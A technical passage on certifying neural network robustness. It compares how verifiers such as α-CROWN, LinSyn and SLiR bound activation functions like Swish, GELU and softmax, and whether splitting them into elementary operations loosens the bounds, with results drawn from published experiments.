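Straight-line bounds can instead be tuned for the final bound, without trying to minimize the area at each neuron. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for sigmoid and tanh with only two numbers for the whole network. The first is a starting position for each tangent point. The second is a factor that moves each point away from zero until its tangent is sound. SMAC, a general-purpose tuning program, tries different pairs and keeps the one that gives the best lower bound on the network's margin. On average, this raised the bound by 25 per cent over the previous best method.

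Two numbers cannot give every neuron a suitable slope. α-CROWN can tune each neuron's slope separately, but it requires a family of sound lines for each activation function, and nobody has written one for most functions. LinSyn and SOL don't supply one, because they would have to prove soundness again after every change of slope.

SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, creates such a family for almost any function. The program picks a slope m and computes the highest offset that keeps the line below the function:

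b(m) = the minimum of f(x) − m·x over [l, u].

For an upper line, it takes the maximum instead. The line m·x + b(m) is sound for every m by construction, so an optimizer can change the slope freely. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], the lower lines in the comparison above have b(0) = b(1) = −0.2785, b(½) = 0 and b(1.0632) = −0.3702.

Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on Swish(z) alone and starts from the least-area line. This line is lowest at z = −1.5 and touches the curve at z = 1.66. Near this slope, the bound changes by about −1.5 − 1.66 = −3.16 per unit of slope, so the optimizer should lower the slope. Lowering it by 0.1 raises the bound from −1.97 to −1.68, and further steps bring it to −0.28. In a network, the program computes such gradients for all neurons at once and adjusts all the slopes together.

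Kern and colleagues prove that a slope outside the range of the envelope's slopes gives a worse line than the nearest slope inside that range. For the lower envelope of Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], the range is −0.041 to 1.063. The split line's slope of −0.149 is below this range, so another sound line is at least as high everywhere on the interval, regardless of the later layers.

The range can be much narrower. For Log Log on one interval, it was 0.0571 to 0.1248, which an ordinary optimization step can easily overshoot. In an early version without this limit, the sum of the output bounds rose sharply after the first step. In SLiR, the optimizer therefore varies an unrestricted number, which a sigmoid function maps into the permitted range.

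### Computing the offset quickly

Computing b(m) requires a minimum over the whole interval, for every neuron and every optimization step. Some functions allow a shortcut. The minimum occurs either at an end point or where f′(x) = m, and for the sigmoid the second condition is

s(1 − s) = m, so s = ½ ± √(¼ − m).

The program evaluates f(x) − m·x at the points where f′(x) = m and at the two ends of the interval, and takes the smallest value. For Swish, these points are the solutions of s + x·s(1 − s) = m, where s is the sigmoid of x, and this equation has no closed-form solution.

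In such cases SLiR replaces the curve with two broken lines, one proved to lie below it and one above. It builds them before the optimization starts, working from left to right and making each segment as long as possible while keeping the estimated error near 0.0001. Ordinary numerical routines are good enough for this step because SLiR then shifts each segment far enough to guarantee that it stays on the correct side of the curve. The minimum of a broken line minus m·x always lies at an end of a segment, so each later step only compares a few numbers. SLiR uses the same pair of broken lines for all neurons in a layer.

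The proof uses a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. Take Swish on [1, 2], which is 0.731 at the left end and 1.762 at the right. If its slope never exceeds 1.1 in size, the curve must stay above two lines, one falling rightward from the left end and the other falling leftward from the right end, both at a rate of 1.1. The lines cross near x = 1.03 at a height of 0.696, so Swish cannot go below 0.696 on this interval. The program then evaluates the function at the crossing point, which gives two smaller V-shaped bounds, and repeats this wherever the bound is lowest. SLiR applies the method to the difference between the function and a segment, and tightens the result by using separate slope limits for different parts of the curve.

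To add a function, a user has to supply only its definition and either the formula for the critical points or a steepness limit. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for the functions they share with α-CROWN, about a ninth of what α-CROWN uses. But if the steepness limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The program can return a line that crosses the curve, and the later steps would not reveal the error. Swish's slope reaches 1.0998 at the right inflection point, but a user might enter 1 because the function looks like a smoothed ReLU. GELU's maximum slope is about 1.129.

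## How much does splitting cost in measured results?

A whole-function bound is tighter on each neuron, but users of a verifier care about how many properties it can prove and how long the proofs take. Paulsen and Wang measured both in 2022 by comparing LinSyn with auto_LiRPA, which then had to split Swish and GELU. LinSyn runs as a module inside auto_LiRPA, so both tools used the same back-substitution and differed only in the bounding lines for the activation functions.

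### The 2022 comparison

Paulsen and Wang trained nine networks. Three classify handwritten digits from MNIST and have 2,608 neurons each, and three are the larger CIFAR-10 classifiers. The other three use activation functions that take two inputs, and classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each network, they took 100 random test inputs, discarded the misclassified ones, and tried to prove that no perturbation of size ε changes the class. They set ε to 8/255 for MNIST, 1/255 for CIFAR-10, and 0.04 for the text networks. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, 8/255 is eight steps.

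The table gives the results for the image classifiers. Log-log is an S-shaped function similar to sigmoid.

| Network | Certified share, split | Certified share, whole | Seconds, split | Seconds, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 | 796 |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 | 814 |
| MNIST, log-log | 0% | 24% | 38 | 867 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 | 1,077 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 | 1,163 |
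| CIFAR-10, log-log | 59% | 69% | 98 | 717 |

LinSyn certified more images than splitting on all six networks. For Swish and log-log, LinSyn took 7 to 53 times as long, mostly because of its solver calls, but even a 796-second run averages only about 8 seconds per image. For GELU, splitting was also slow because of the long graph, and on CIFAR-10 it took longer than LinSyn and certified no images.

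The certified share can exaggerate a difference in tightness or hide it, because an image counts only if the lower bound on its margin is positive. Suppose that splitting puts this bound 4 units below the true minimum and LinSyn puts it 1 unit below. Both methods then certify an image whose true minimum is 5, neither certifies one whose minimum is 0.5, and only LinSyn certifies images with minimums between 1 and 4. If most images lie in that range, the certified share is close to zero with splitting and close to 100% with LinSyn. Something like this probably happened with GELU on MNIST.

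The widths of the output intervals don't depend on such a threshold. Paulsen and Wang found that LinSyn's intervals were often 2 to 5 times narrower. The MNIST networks have three layers of activation functions, so an extra widening of 1.3 to 1.7 times per layer would produce this ratio. If the widening multiplies from layer to layer, deeper networks would lose more tightness, but none of the image classifiers has more than four such layers.

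The comparison has weaknesses. Paulsen and Wang were testing their own method and trained only one network for each combination of data set and function. They also ran auto_LiRPA with its default bounds, without tuning the slopes for the final bound or using branch-and-bound.

### A loss without a repeated variable

Paulsen and Wang say LinSyn does better on Swish because both factors of the product depend on x. This cannot explain the results for log-log, which has no product.

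The formula for log-log needs checking, because it appears in two versions. In the running text, Paulsen and Wang print 1 − e^(e^(−x)), which is negative for every x, although they require such a function to stay between 0 and 1. Their chart of the tested functions gives

log-log(x) = 1 − e^(−e^x),

which rises from 0 to 1. Kern and colleagues use this version too, so the other is almost certainly a misprint.

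In the correct formula, x appears only once, so the whole loss in the linear bounds is nesting loss, which can be large. On [−2, 2], the true value at x = 0 is 0.632. The chord of the inner exponential is 3.762 at that point, which gives an upper bound of 1 − e^(−3.762) = 0.977. For the lower bound, the verifier must replace 1 − e^(−t), where t = e^x, by its chord over all values of t from 0.135 to 7.389, and at t = 1 this chord is 0.231. The envelope at x = 0 runs from 0.537 to 0.675, so the combined bound is more than five times as wide. On [−5, 5], the combined bound at x = 0 runs from 0.013 to 1.000 and barely constrains the function, while the envelope runs from 0.376 to 0.780.

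Numerical overflow, as well as nesting, may have caused the 0 per cent on MNIST. When Kern and colleagues ran a newer version of the software on log-log networks, it returned NaN. An exponential inside an exponential overflows easily, and a verifier that handles NaN safely certifies nothing when this happens. Overflow cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because splitting still certified 59 per cent there, but the difference is small. Kern and colleagues' later counts suggest that this network classified only 39 of the 100 photographs correctly, so 59 and 69 per cent would be 23 and 27 images.

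### Evidence from global optimization

Wilhelm and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on nesting and also show what happens when the program can branch. They compared envelopes with split bounds in their own global optimizer, EAGO, which, like MAiNGO, minimizes a network's output by branch-and-bound over the inputs. Loose bounds prevent EAGO from solving a problem only if it reaches the time limit, which was 15 minutes per problem.

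They generated 100 random networks and solved the problem for each activation function. The networks had 2 to 5 inputs, 1 to 4 hidden layers and 2 to 5 neurons per layer, with all weights and inputs between −1 and 1. The times in the table are shifted geometric means, calculated by adding 1 second to each time, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting 1 second. This limits the influence of a few very slow problems.

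| Function | Solved of 100, split | Solved of 100, envelope | Mean seconds, split | Mean seconds, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 94 | 96 | 4.16 | 1.09 |
| Softplus | 88 | 93 | 7.19 | 2.43 |
| Swish | 78 | 91 | 36.77 | 5.04 |
| GELU | 59 | 76 | 82.69 | 19.62 |

The number of solved sigmoid problems hardly changed because the split left only 2 of them unfinished. It also left 5 softplus problems unfinished, while the envelopes left none of either type. These counts exclude 4 sigmoid and 7 softplus problems that EAGO wrongly declared infeasible with either kind of bound. Any point of the input box is a feasible solution, and Wilhelm and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to rounding errors.

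Splitting has a clearer effect on solving times. Sigmoid and softplus contain x only once, yet splitting them made the solver three to four times slower. Nesting loss therefore slows the solver even when no variable is repeated. Swish has the largest slowdown, a factor of 7.3. Wilhelm and colleagues split it as x/(1 + exp(−x)), so this figure probably overstates the loss for a verifier with a built-in rule for sigmoid.

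On the problems that EAGO did not finish, the split also left the proven bound much further from the best value found. The average relative gap for Swish was 9.9 with the split and 0.17 with the envelope. For GELU, the gaps were 33 and 0.95.

The results also depend on how the solver connects the pieces of a split function. BARON, which may add variables for the intermediate quantities, solved 87 of the Swish problems in a mean time of 9.58 seconds without an envelope for Swish. This was better than EAGO with the split and nearly as good as EAGO with the envelope. But SCIP, an open-source solver that also adds such variables, solved only 64. On softplus, BARON took 1.36 seconds, less than EAGO with the envelope. Wilhelm and colleagues suspect that BARON detects that softplus is convex before it starts solving, which would amount to treating the function as a whole.

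These results support Paulsen and Wang's from a different field and with different software, although Wilhelm and colleagues were also testing their own bounds. The networks have at most 20 hidden neurons and random weights. Wilhelm and colleagues used random weights because they knew of no public collection of optimization problems with trained networks, but they expect trained networks to behave similarly. The small size probably makes splitting activation functions look better than it would in an image classifier. EAGO can make up for loose bounds by subdividing the ranges of at most five inputs, but it could not do this in the same way for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image.

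### The same networks in 2026

Four years later, Kern and colleagues tested image classifiers that Paulsen and Wang had trained, with the same layer sizes, ε and 100 images as in 2022. When they reran LinSyn, it certified 76 MNIST images for Swish and 72 for GELU. This matches the 2022 shares, so the networks are very probably the same ones. Kern and colleagues count certified images out of all 100, including misclassified ones, which makes the CIFAR-10 results look lower. LinSyn's 35 per cent for Swish becomes 23 images because the network misclassifies about a third of the photographs.

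The comparison used α-CROWN, which tunes slopes but does not branch. Without tuning, it certified 34 MNIST images and 2 CIFAR-10 images for Swish. Those 2 are 3 per cent of the roughly 65 CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, the same result that splitting gave in 2022. The library evidently still splits Swish, and its untuned bounds are about as loose as they were then.

For GELU, the library had gained the dedicated rule that Shi and colleagues describe. The count rose from 1 to 64 on MNIST and from 0 to 11 on CIFAR-10, again without tuning. On MNIST, the time fell from 359 seconds to 6.7 seconds, though on different hardware. This comparison comes closest to an experiment on splitting alone. The library's own developers wrote the new rule, so bias towards a competing tool cannot explain the gain. Other parts of the library changed in those years, but the Swish results stayed the same,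 which suggests that those changes mattered little here.

The next table shows how many of the 100 MNIST images each tool certified before and after tuning. SLiR is Kern and colleagues' method for whole functions. The sigmoid and tanh networks come from a different collection and have six layers of 500 neurons. SLiR used its exact formulas for these two functions. LiSHT is x · tanh(x).

| Function | Treatment in α-CROWN | α-CROWN, untuned | α-CROWN, tuned | SLiR, untuned | SLiR, tuned |
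|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | own rule | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Tanh | own rule | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| GELU | own rule | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | split | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | split | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | split | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| arctan(x)² − x | split | 1 | 3 | 18 | 25 |

SLiR leads α-CROWN by at most 8 images when α-CROWN has its own rule for the function, and by at least 17 when α-CROWN splits it. If this lead came mainly from better optimization or a better implementation, it should be similar in both groups.

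The last row is further evidence of nesting loss. The formula contains x twice, but a linear verifier represents the subtracted x exactly, so the loss must come from arctan(x)². In that term x appears only once, provided that the library has a rule for squares instead of treating them as products of two separate factors.

The whole-function counts probably don't depend on one implementation, because other teams' programs produced similar results. For Swish on MNIST, Biktairov and Deshmukh's program SOL certified 76 images, the same number as LinSyn and SLiR. For GELU, SOL certified 73 images, while LinSyn and an untuned SLiR each certified 72.

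### How much tuning recovers

Slope tuning was the main omission from the 2022 comparison. On the MNIST Swish network, tuning raised the number of images α-CROWN certified from 34 to 47, recovering 13 of the 42 lost to splitting, but it also raised the total time from about 10 seconds to 3,959. Without tuning, SLiR certified 76 images in 567 seconds. On CIFAR-10, tuning raised the number certified with the split from 2 to 5, while SLiR certified 23. Tuning can choose the best line that the split allows, but for Swish every such line may be poor. This fits the calculation for Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], where no mixture of the two lower McCormick planes improved the bound at the centre of the interval.

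Kern and colleagues ran both tools for 20 gradient steps on each lower and upper output bound. A split function has more adjustable lines than a whole one, so a longer run might have helped α-CROWN more, but it would also have widened the difference in time.

Splitting is not always faster. On CIFAR-10 with Mish activations, α-CROWN, which splits Mish, took 451 seconds without tuning and certified no images, while SLiR took 462 seconds and certified 19. With tuning, α-CROWN took more than 21 hours for one image, and SLiR took about five hours for 20. Kern and colleagues explain that splitting Mish into many elementary steps makes the network effectively deeper. The verifier has to run back-substitution for each layer of steps, so the time grows with the square of the number of steps.

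Kern and colleagues used the network's gradient to search for perturbations that change the class. This attack found none for 86 of the MNIST Swish images, so at most 86 can be robust. SLiR certified 76 of them, the tuned split 47 and the untuned split 34. Each of the 10 images that SLiR did not certify is either robust or has a counterexample that the attack missed.

Tight bounds on the activation function are sometimes not enough to certify an image. On the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, neither α-CROWN nor SLiR certified any images, with or without tuning, although the attack failed on 56 images. Both tools replace every neuron with two straight lines, and on this network that alone seems to lose too much precision.

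Kern and colleagues' summary figure of "up to 7.8×" more verified properties appears to come from LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR certified 86 images and the best competitor, Paulsen and Wang's example-guided method, certified 11. This figure does not compare whole-function bounds with splitting. For Swish, where whole-function bounds and splitting both certify a fair number of images, the ratio between them after tuning is 76 to 47, or about 1.6.

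### What the verification competition can show

An independent competition could provide confirmation, because a method's developers do not run the comparison themselves. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 25 scored benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Their overview lists networks with ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and trigonometric functions, among others, but does not mention Swish or GELU.

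The scoring would not isolate the effect of splitting in any case. Each tool earns 10 points for every property it correctly proves or refutes within the time limit. The tools also differ in their branching strategies, their attacks and the hardware their teams chose, so a higher score could come from any of these. The α,β-CROWN team also filtered a benchmark of small vision transformers, removing the properties that a plain CROWN-like method could easily verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The remaining properties are useful for comparing strong verifiers, but they cannot show how often simple propagation with split functions would have been enough.

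### A fair test now

The published comparisons do not test split bounds against whole-function bounds in the same current verifier, with tuning and branch-and-bound applied to both. The 2022 comparison used neither technique. Kern and colleagues tuned the bounds but did not branch, and Wilhelm and colleagues branched only on tiny networks.

For GELU, such a test would need almost no new code. A tester could export each trained network twice, once with GELU as a single operator and once with it written out as elementary operations. α,β-CROWN should then use its dedicated rule on the first file and split the function in the second. The tester would have to check the verifier's graph to confirm this, and check that both files use the same form of GELU, either erf or tanh. For Swish, the tester would first have to add a whole-function rule, such as SLiR's.

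Both versions should get the same hardware and the same total time, because the split version might compute each bound faster and so examine more branches. Testing several networks trained from different random starting weights would show how much the results vary. The tester should also report the widths of the output intervals before branching and the time to each proof. If branching makes up for splitting, the split version would start with wider intervals but certify about as many images as the unsplit version within the time limit.

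## Is splitting as costly for functions of several inputs?

The other three networks in Paulsen and Wang's 2022 comparison are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. It multiplies pairs of different variables, whereas Swish multiplies x by a function of x. On one of the three LSTMs, splitting certified about as many sentences as whole-function bounds did, in a small fraction of the time.

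### Gates with separate inputs

For each entry c of the state, an LSTM computes

new c = sigmoid(f) · c + sigmoid(i) · tanh(g)

output = sigmoid(o) · tanh(new c)

where f, i, g and o are four weighted sums of the current word and the previous output. The sigmoid factors are gates: a gate near 0 blocks the other factor, and a gate near 1 lets it through. Every product here has the form x · sigmoid(y) or sigmoid(x) · tanh(y).

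If x and y vary independently over their intervals, the pairs (sigmoid(x), tanh(y)) fill the whole box, so the McCormick planes do not have to cover pairs that cannot occur. The only remaining loss is the nesting loss from replacing the sigmoid and the tanh by lines.

Paulsen and Wang's LSTMs have 64 state entries, and the perturbation affects only the numbers that encode the first word of a sentence.

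| Functions in the LSTM | Certified share, split | Certified share, whole | Seconds, split | Seconds, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 | 1,074 |
| Log-log | 16% | 82% | 1,072 | 2,859 |
| Hard tanh | – | 64% | – | 2,300 |

On the standard LSTM, the difference of two percentage points amounts to at most about two sentences. Paulsen and Wang also ran POPQORN, an earlier verifier with bounds designed by hand for exactly these two products. It finds the bounds by a slow gradient search, and it certified 93 per cent in 1,517 seconds. (In that comparison they report 90 per cent for LinSyn, with the same running time as before, so one of LinSyn's two percentages is probably a mistake.) Splitting therefore matched both specialized methods and was about 30 to 40 times faster.

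The log-log network's gates also have separate inputs, but auto_LiRPA had to split the gate function itself because it had a rule for sigmoid and none for log-log. The network's loss in tightness therefore probably comes from nesting and perhaps overflow, as in the image classifiers, and not from the product. If so, a dedicated rule for log-log alone would recover most of the loss, although Paulsen and Wang did not test that combination.

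The entries for hard tanh, which clips its input to [−1, 1], are missing because auto_LiRPA had no rule for the maximum of two quantities. A user could have written the function as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, but this would have used x twice.

### What the two inputs still share

The weighted sums in a gate are separate variables, but they depend on the same word and the same previous output. As an extreme case, suppose that x and y lie in [−1, 1] and y = −x. Then sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) never exceeds 0.207. A method that receives only the two intervals must also allow x = y = 1, where the product is 0.557.

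LinSyn also receives only the intervals, so its planes for the whole gate ignore the shared inputs, as the split does. The near-equal certified shares therefore do not measure how much both methods lose by ignoring them.

Back-substitution can recover part of this loss. In the example, one of the upper McCormick planes, combined with the upper lines for sigmoid and tanh, gives

sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) ≤ 0.194 + 0.180x + 0.220y.

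If x and y vary independently, the right-hand side reaches 0.59. But the verifier keeps x and y as symbols until it gets to the inputs they share. Substituting y = −x then leaves 0.194 − 0.040x, which is at most 0.234, close to the true maximum.

### Gated units in language models

SwiGLU computes Swish(g) · u from two weighted sums, g and u. The outer multiplication resembles an LSTM gate, so splitting it should loosen the bounds only slightly, but the inner one, g · sigmoid(g), uses g twice.

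Suppose g lies in [−1.5, 5.5] and u in [1, 2]. If the verifier splits everything, interval arithmetic gives [−1.49, 5.48] for the Swish and [−2.99, 10.96] for the unit. If it instead bounds Swish as a whole function, it gets [−0.28, 5.48] for the Swish and [−0.56, 10.96] for the unit. The unit's range is then exact because g and u each enter the calculation only once. A verifier may therefore need a whole-function rule only for Swish and can use the usual multiplication rule for the rest. Similarly, SiTU needs a whole-function rule for its first bracket, 4 tanh(g/4) · sigmoid(g), while its second bracket is only a rescaled tanh.

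The verifier cannot apply the rule if the exported graph first multiplies sigmoid(g) by u and then multiplies the result by g, because no single node or group of adjacent nodes then computes Swish.

### Softmax in four steps

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a function with many more inputs. For each word, an attention layer computes a score for every word in the text. Softmax turns the scores x₁, …, x_K into positive weights that sum to one:

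pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_K)).

The layer then uses these weights to average a set of vectors, one per word.

In the first verifier for Transformers, Shi and colleagues split softmax in 2020 into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. Take two scores, both in [−1, 1]. Each exponential lies in [0.368, 2.718], their sum in [0.736, 5.437], and its reciprocal in [0.184, 1.359]. Multiplying the reciprocal by exp(x₁) gives

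p₁ ∈ [0.068, 3.695].

The true range is [0.119, 0.881], and no weight can exceed 1. The calculated upper bound is too high because exp(x₁) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the calculation sets it to 2.718 in the numerator but 0.368 in the denominator.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(xᵢ) removes the repetition:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ − xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all j other than i. For the two scores, x₂ − x₁ lies in [−2, 2], the denominator in [1.135, 8.389] and p₁ in [0.119, 0.881], which is exact. With more scores, xᵢ appears in several differences, but the range stays exact for independent scores. Raising xᵢ lowers every difference, so all its occurrences push the weight in the same direction.

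The new form has a second advantage when the scores depend on the same inputs. Suppose x₁ = t and x₂ = t + 0.5, with t in [−1, 1]. The two score intervals alone only bound p₁ between 0.076 and 0.818. But a linear verifier can subtract the two expressions symbolically to get x₂ − x₁ = 0.5, which fixes p₁ at 0.378. However, the new form needs K(K − 1) exponentials for K scores instead of K, because each weight has its own set of differences.

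### Bounding the rewritten softmax

With two scores, the rewritten softmax is the sigmoid of x₁ − x₂, so it has the same nesting loss as that sigmoid when a verifier splits it. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to reduce this loss.

The baseline combines earlier rules and bounds each step with straight lines, first for the exponentials and then for the reciprocal. The first alternative keeps the same two steps and still uses a chord as the upper bound at each, but its lower bounds are the exponentials and the reciprocal themselves instead of their tangents. The combined bounds on the weight are therefore curved, and a linear verifier takes a tangent plane to them only at the end.

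Their second alternative uses a different split:

pᵢ = exp(−L), where L = ln(1 + Σ exp(xⱼ − xᵢ)).

L is a convex function of the scores, so the verifier can use its negative without further approximation when bounding the weight from above. Wei and colleagues prove that the resulting upper bound is always at least as tight as the curved bound from the reciprocal. They prove the same for the lower bound only with two scores. With more scores, the reciprocal's lower bound is occasionally tighter.

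When the difference between two scores can range over [−2, 2], their formulas give the following bounds on p₁ at the point where the scores are equal. The true value there is 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval only | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Straight lines at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved bounds through the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved bounds through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |
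| Envelope | 0.473 | 0.527 |

The upper bound from straight lines is looser than the constant interval bound. This can happen because the tangent to the exponential has to stay nonnegative over the whole range, which forces its point of contact far to the left. In tests with random scores, Wei and colleagues found cases where the straight-line upper bound was at least ten times as far from the true weight as the constant bound.

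They then certified image classifiers with attention layers on 500 MNIST images. The table gives the percentage of all 500 images certified for a perturbation of 5/256. The last column uses the version of the logarithm bound that first subtracts the score expected to be largest.

| Network | Lines at each step | Reciprocal, one tangent plane | Logarithm, one tangent plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 67.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
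| Medium | 30.0 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
| Large | 13.0 | 29.4 | 41.2 |

The first two columns use the same split. Postponing the tangents to the end more than doubled the certified share on the medium and large networks, so nesting inside softmax was a major source of looseness there. The choice of method hardly mattered on a Transformer for film reviews, where all methods certified 68.8 per cent at the smallest perturbation and between 26.4 and 28.2 per cent at the largest.

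*GaLileo* (2024) also bounds softmax as a whole, using planes that depend on all the scores. It certifies perturbations up to 3.24 times as large as those certified by the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues (which later papers call CROWN-BaF), and takes about as long.

### Weights that sum to one

Even exact ranges for the individual weights do not capture how the weights depend on each other. Suppose an attention layer averages the values 10 and 11 with the weights from the two-score example. Because the weights sum to one, the result is 10p₁ + 11p₂ = 10 + p₂, which lies between 10.12 and 10.88. A verifier that treats the weights as independent numbers in [0.119, 0.881] computes [2.50, 18.50], because it allows both weights to be small or both to be large at once.

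Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues address both problems with their verifier DeepT, presented in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). According to Wei and colleagues, DeepT uses the rewritten form of softmax, which saves a multiplication, and, unlike the 2020 method, explicitly enforces that the weights sum to one. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which different quantities can share the same underlying variables.

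Bonaert and colleagues report certified perturbations 28 times as large on average as the previous best. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, write that DeepT is faster than the backward form of the 2020 method but does not certify more. The two papers may use different baselines, since the 2020 paper contains a slow version that uses back-substitution throughout and a faster one that uses it only outside the attention layers. Either way, the factor of 28 reflects the whole verifier, not only its treatment of softmax.

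Another way to use the sum is to bound the weighted average directly. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact minimum of c₁p₁ + … + c_K p_K when the coefficients c are fixed and each score varies freely in its own interval. Raising a score pulls the average towards that score's coefficient. At the minimum, scores with coefficients below the average should therefore be at their upper ends, and those with coefficients above it at their lower ends. After sorting the coefficients, the program only has to try K + 1 cut-off points.

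For example, let three scores lie in [−1, 1], with coefficients 10, 11 and 15. The weighted sum is 12 when all the scores are −1 or all are 1. It is 10.64 when only the first score is 1 and the others are −1, and 10.79 when the first two are 1 and the third is −1, so the minimum is 10.64. Using separate intervals for the weights would give a lower bound of 2.28.

No method that receives only the coefficients and the score intervals can improve on this bound. In a test on telling handwritten zeros from ones, with images cut into 16 patches and a perturbation of 0.03, the bound raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. On all ten digits the share was much lower, rising from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. For some small attention blocks, the method also certified more than branch-and-bound did with ten minutes per image, and it took less than a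 tenth of a second.

The remaining looseness comes from outside the softmax. The scores usually depend on the same inputs, so many combinations of scores in their box never occur. The vectors being averaged also depend on those inputs, but the method first replaces their contributions with fixed lower bounds. It also minimizes each word's average separately, although there may be no single input that produces all the minima. For networks with further layers after attention, Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore also compute an ordinary CROWN bound and keep the larger of the two.

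*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps all the weights as expressions in the same variables, so a later subtraction such as p₁ − p₂ preserves their relation. For the three scores above, separate intervals give a lower bound of −0.724 on p₁ − p₂, and the true minimum is −0.680. The two are close because one weight tends to be small when the other is large, which is the worst case that interval arithmetic assumes for a difference. Separate intervals lose far more tightness on a sum, so keeping the relation between the weights gains more there.

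### Products of queries and keys

For each word, an attention layer computes two lists of weighted sums, the query and the key. To compute the attention score from one word to another, the layer multiplies matching entries of the first word's query and the second word's key, adds the products, and divides by a constant. With 512 entries per word and a text of 32 words, computing all the scores takes 32 · 32 · 512, or about 524,000, multiplications.

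When an attention score compares two different words, the query and key entries being multiplied are separate variables, as in an LSTM gate. But attention also computes a score for each word with itself, and then the query and key are weighted sums of the same numbers. If an entry of the query is 2x and the matching entry of the key is 3x, their product is 6x², which is never negative. For x in [−2, 2], a multiplication rule that uses only the intervals [−4, 4] and [−6, 6] gives a lower bound of −24.

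The 2020 method always uses the same one of the two lower McCormick planes. Huang and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead tune a weighted average of the two for each product. Liu and colleagues arrive at it by writing the higher of the two planes as

plane₁ + ReLU(plane₂ − plane₁)

and replacing the ReLU by a line with slope α. This leaves (1 − α) · plane₁ + α · plane₂, the same kind of average that α,β-CROWN uses for multiplication.

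They also test a quick rule that picks one plane without tuning, based on whether the ReLU's input range extends further above or below zero. Under their published formulas, the range extends equally far in both directions for every product, which is another form of the volume tie between the planes. The rule still changes their experimental results, so their program probably computes the range differently, perhaps by tracing the planes back to the network's inputs.

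The gains from tuning grow with depth. On one-layer networks, Liu and colleagues certify perturbations about as large as the 2020 method does, but with six layers the certified perturbations are up to 3.6 times as large. Huang and colleagues report smaller gains on three-layer networks, about 9 per cent on Yelp reviews and 3 per cent on film reviews, for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. Each check took up to 100 seconds instead of 21. Both groups compare their methods with the 2020 method, not with a current version of α,β-CROWN.

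### Layer normalization

Transformers repeatedly rescale the list of numbers that represents each word. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the list from each entry and divides by the standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / √(v + δ),

where m is the mean, v is the average of the squared differences from it, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and offset follow. The mean and the differences are weighted sums, so a linear verifier represents them exactly. The squares, the root and the division are nonlinear, and all of them depend on the same list.

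A list of two entries shows how much tightness the split can lose. Let x₁ lie in [2, 4] and x₂ in [0, 1], and ignore δ. Then x₁ − m and the standard deviation both equal (x₁ − x₂)/2, so y₁ is always exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the denominator separately, each by [0.5, 2], and returns [0.25, 4] for y₁.

If the two intervals overlap, the standard deviation can be close to zero, and the loss of tightness is much larger. For example, if both entries lie in [0, 1] and δ = 0.00001, the difference from the mean lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the denominator can be as small as 0.0032. The computed range for y₁ is then about [−158, 158], while the true output stays between −1 and 1.

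In a list of n numbers, no entry can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so with 256 entries no output can exceed 16 in absolute value before the learned scale is applied. A verifier could tighten its interval by intersecting it with this limit, much as DeepT uses the fact that softmax weights sum to 1.

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues instead simplified the network by removing the division by the standard deviation from the normalization step. This leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is a weighted sum. They report tighter bounds and comparable accuracy. But the proofs apply only to networks trained without the division, because removing it from a trained standard Transformer would change its predictions.

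For experiments with the original form, they also give rules for squares and roots. The lower line for the square must stay nonnegative because the next step takes a root. On a positive interval [l, u], this requires a tangent point no greater than 2l. Their formula takes the larger of the midpoint and 2l, but it should take the smaller. On [1, 5], for instance, it picks the midpoint, 3, and the tangent at 3 has the value −3 at the left end of the interval. The tangent at 2 is zero at that end, so it is allowed. The tangent at 3 is still a sound lower bound on the square, but the rule for the root cannot use a negative input.

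The networks of up to six layers that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 for their main tests still omit the variance from layer normalization. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's networks have no layer normalization.

### How large a Transformer can a verifier handle?

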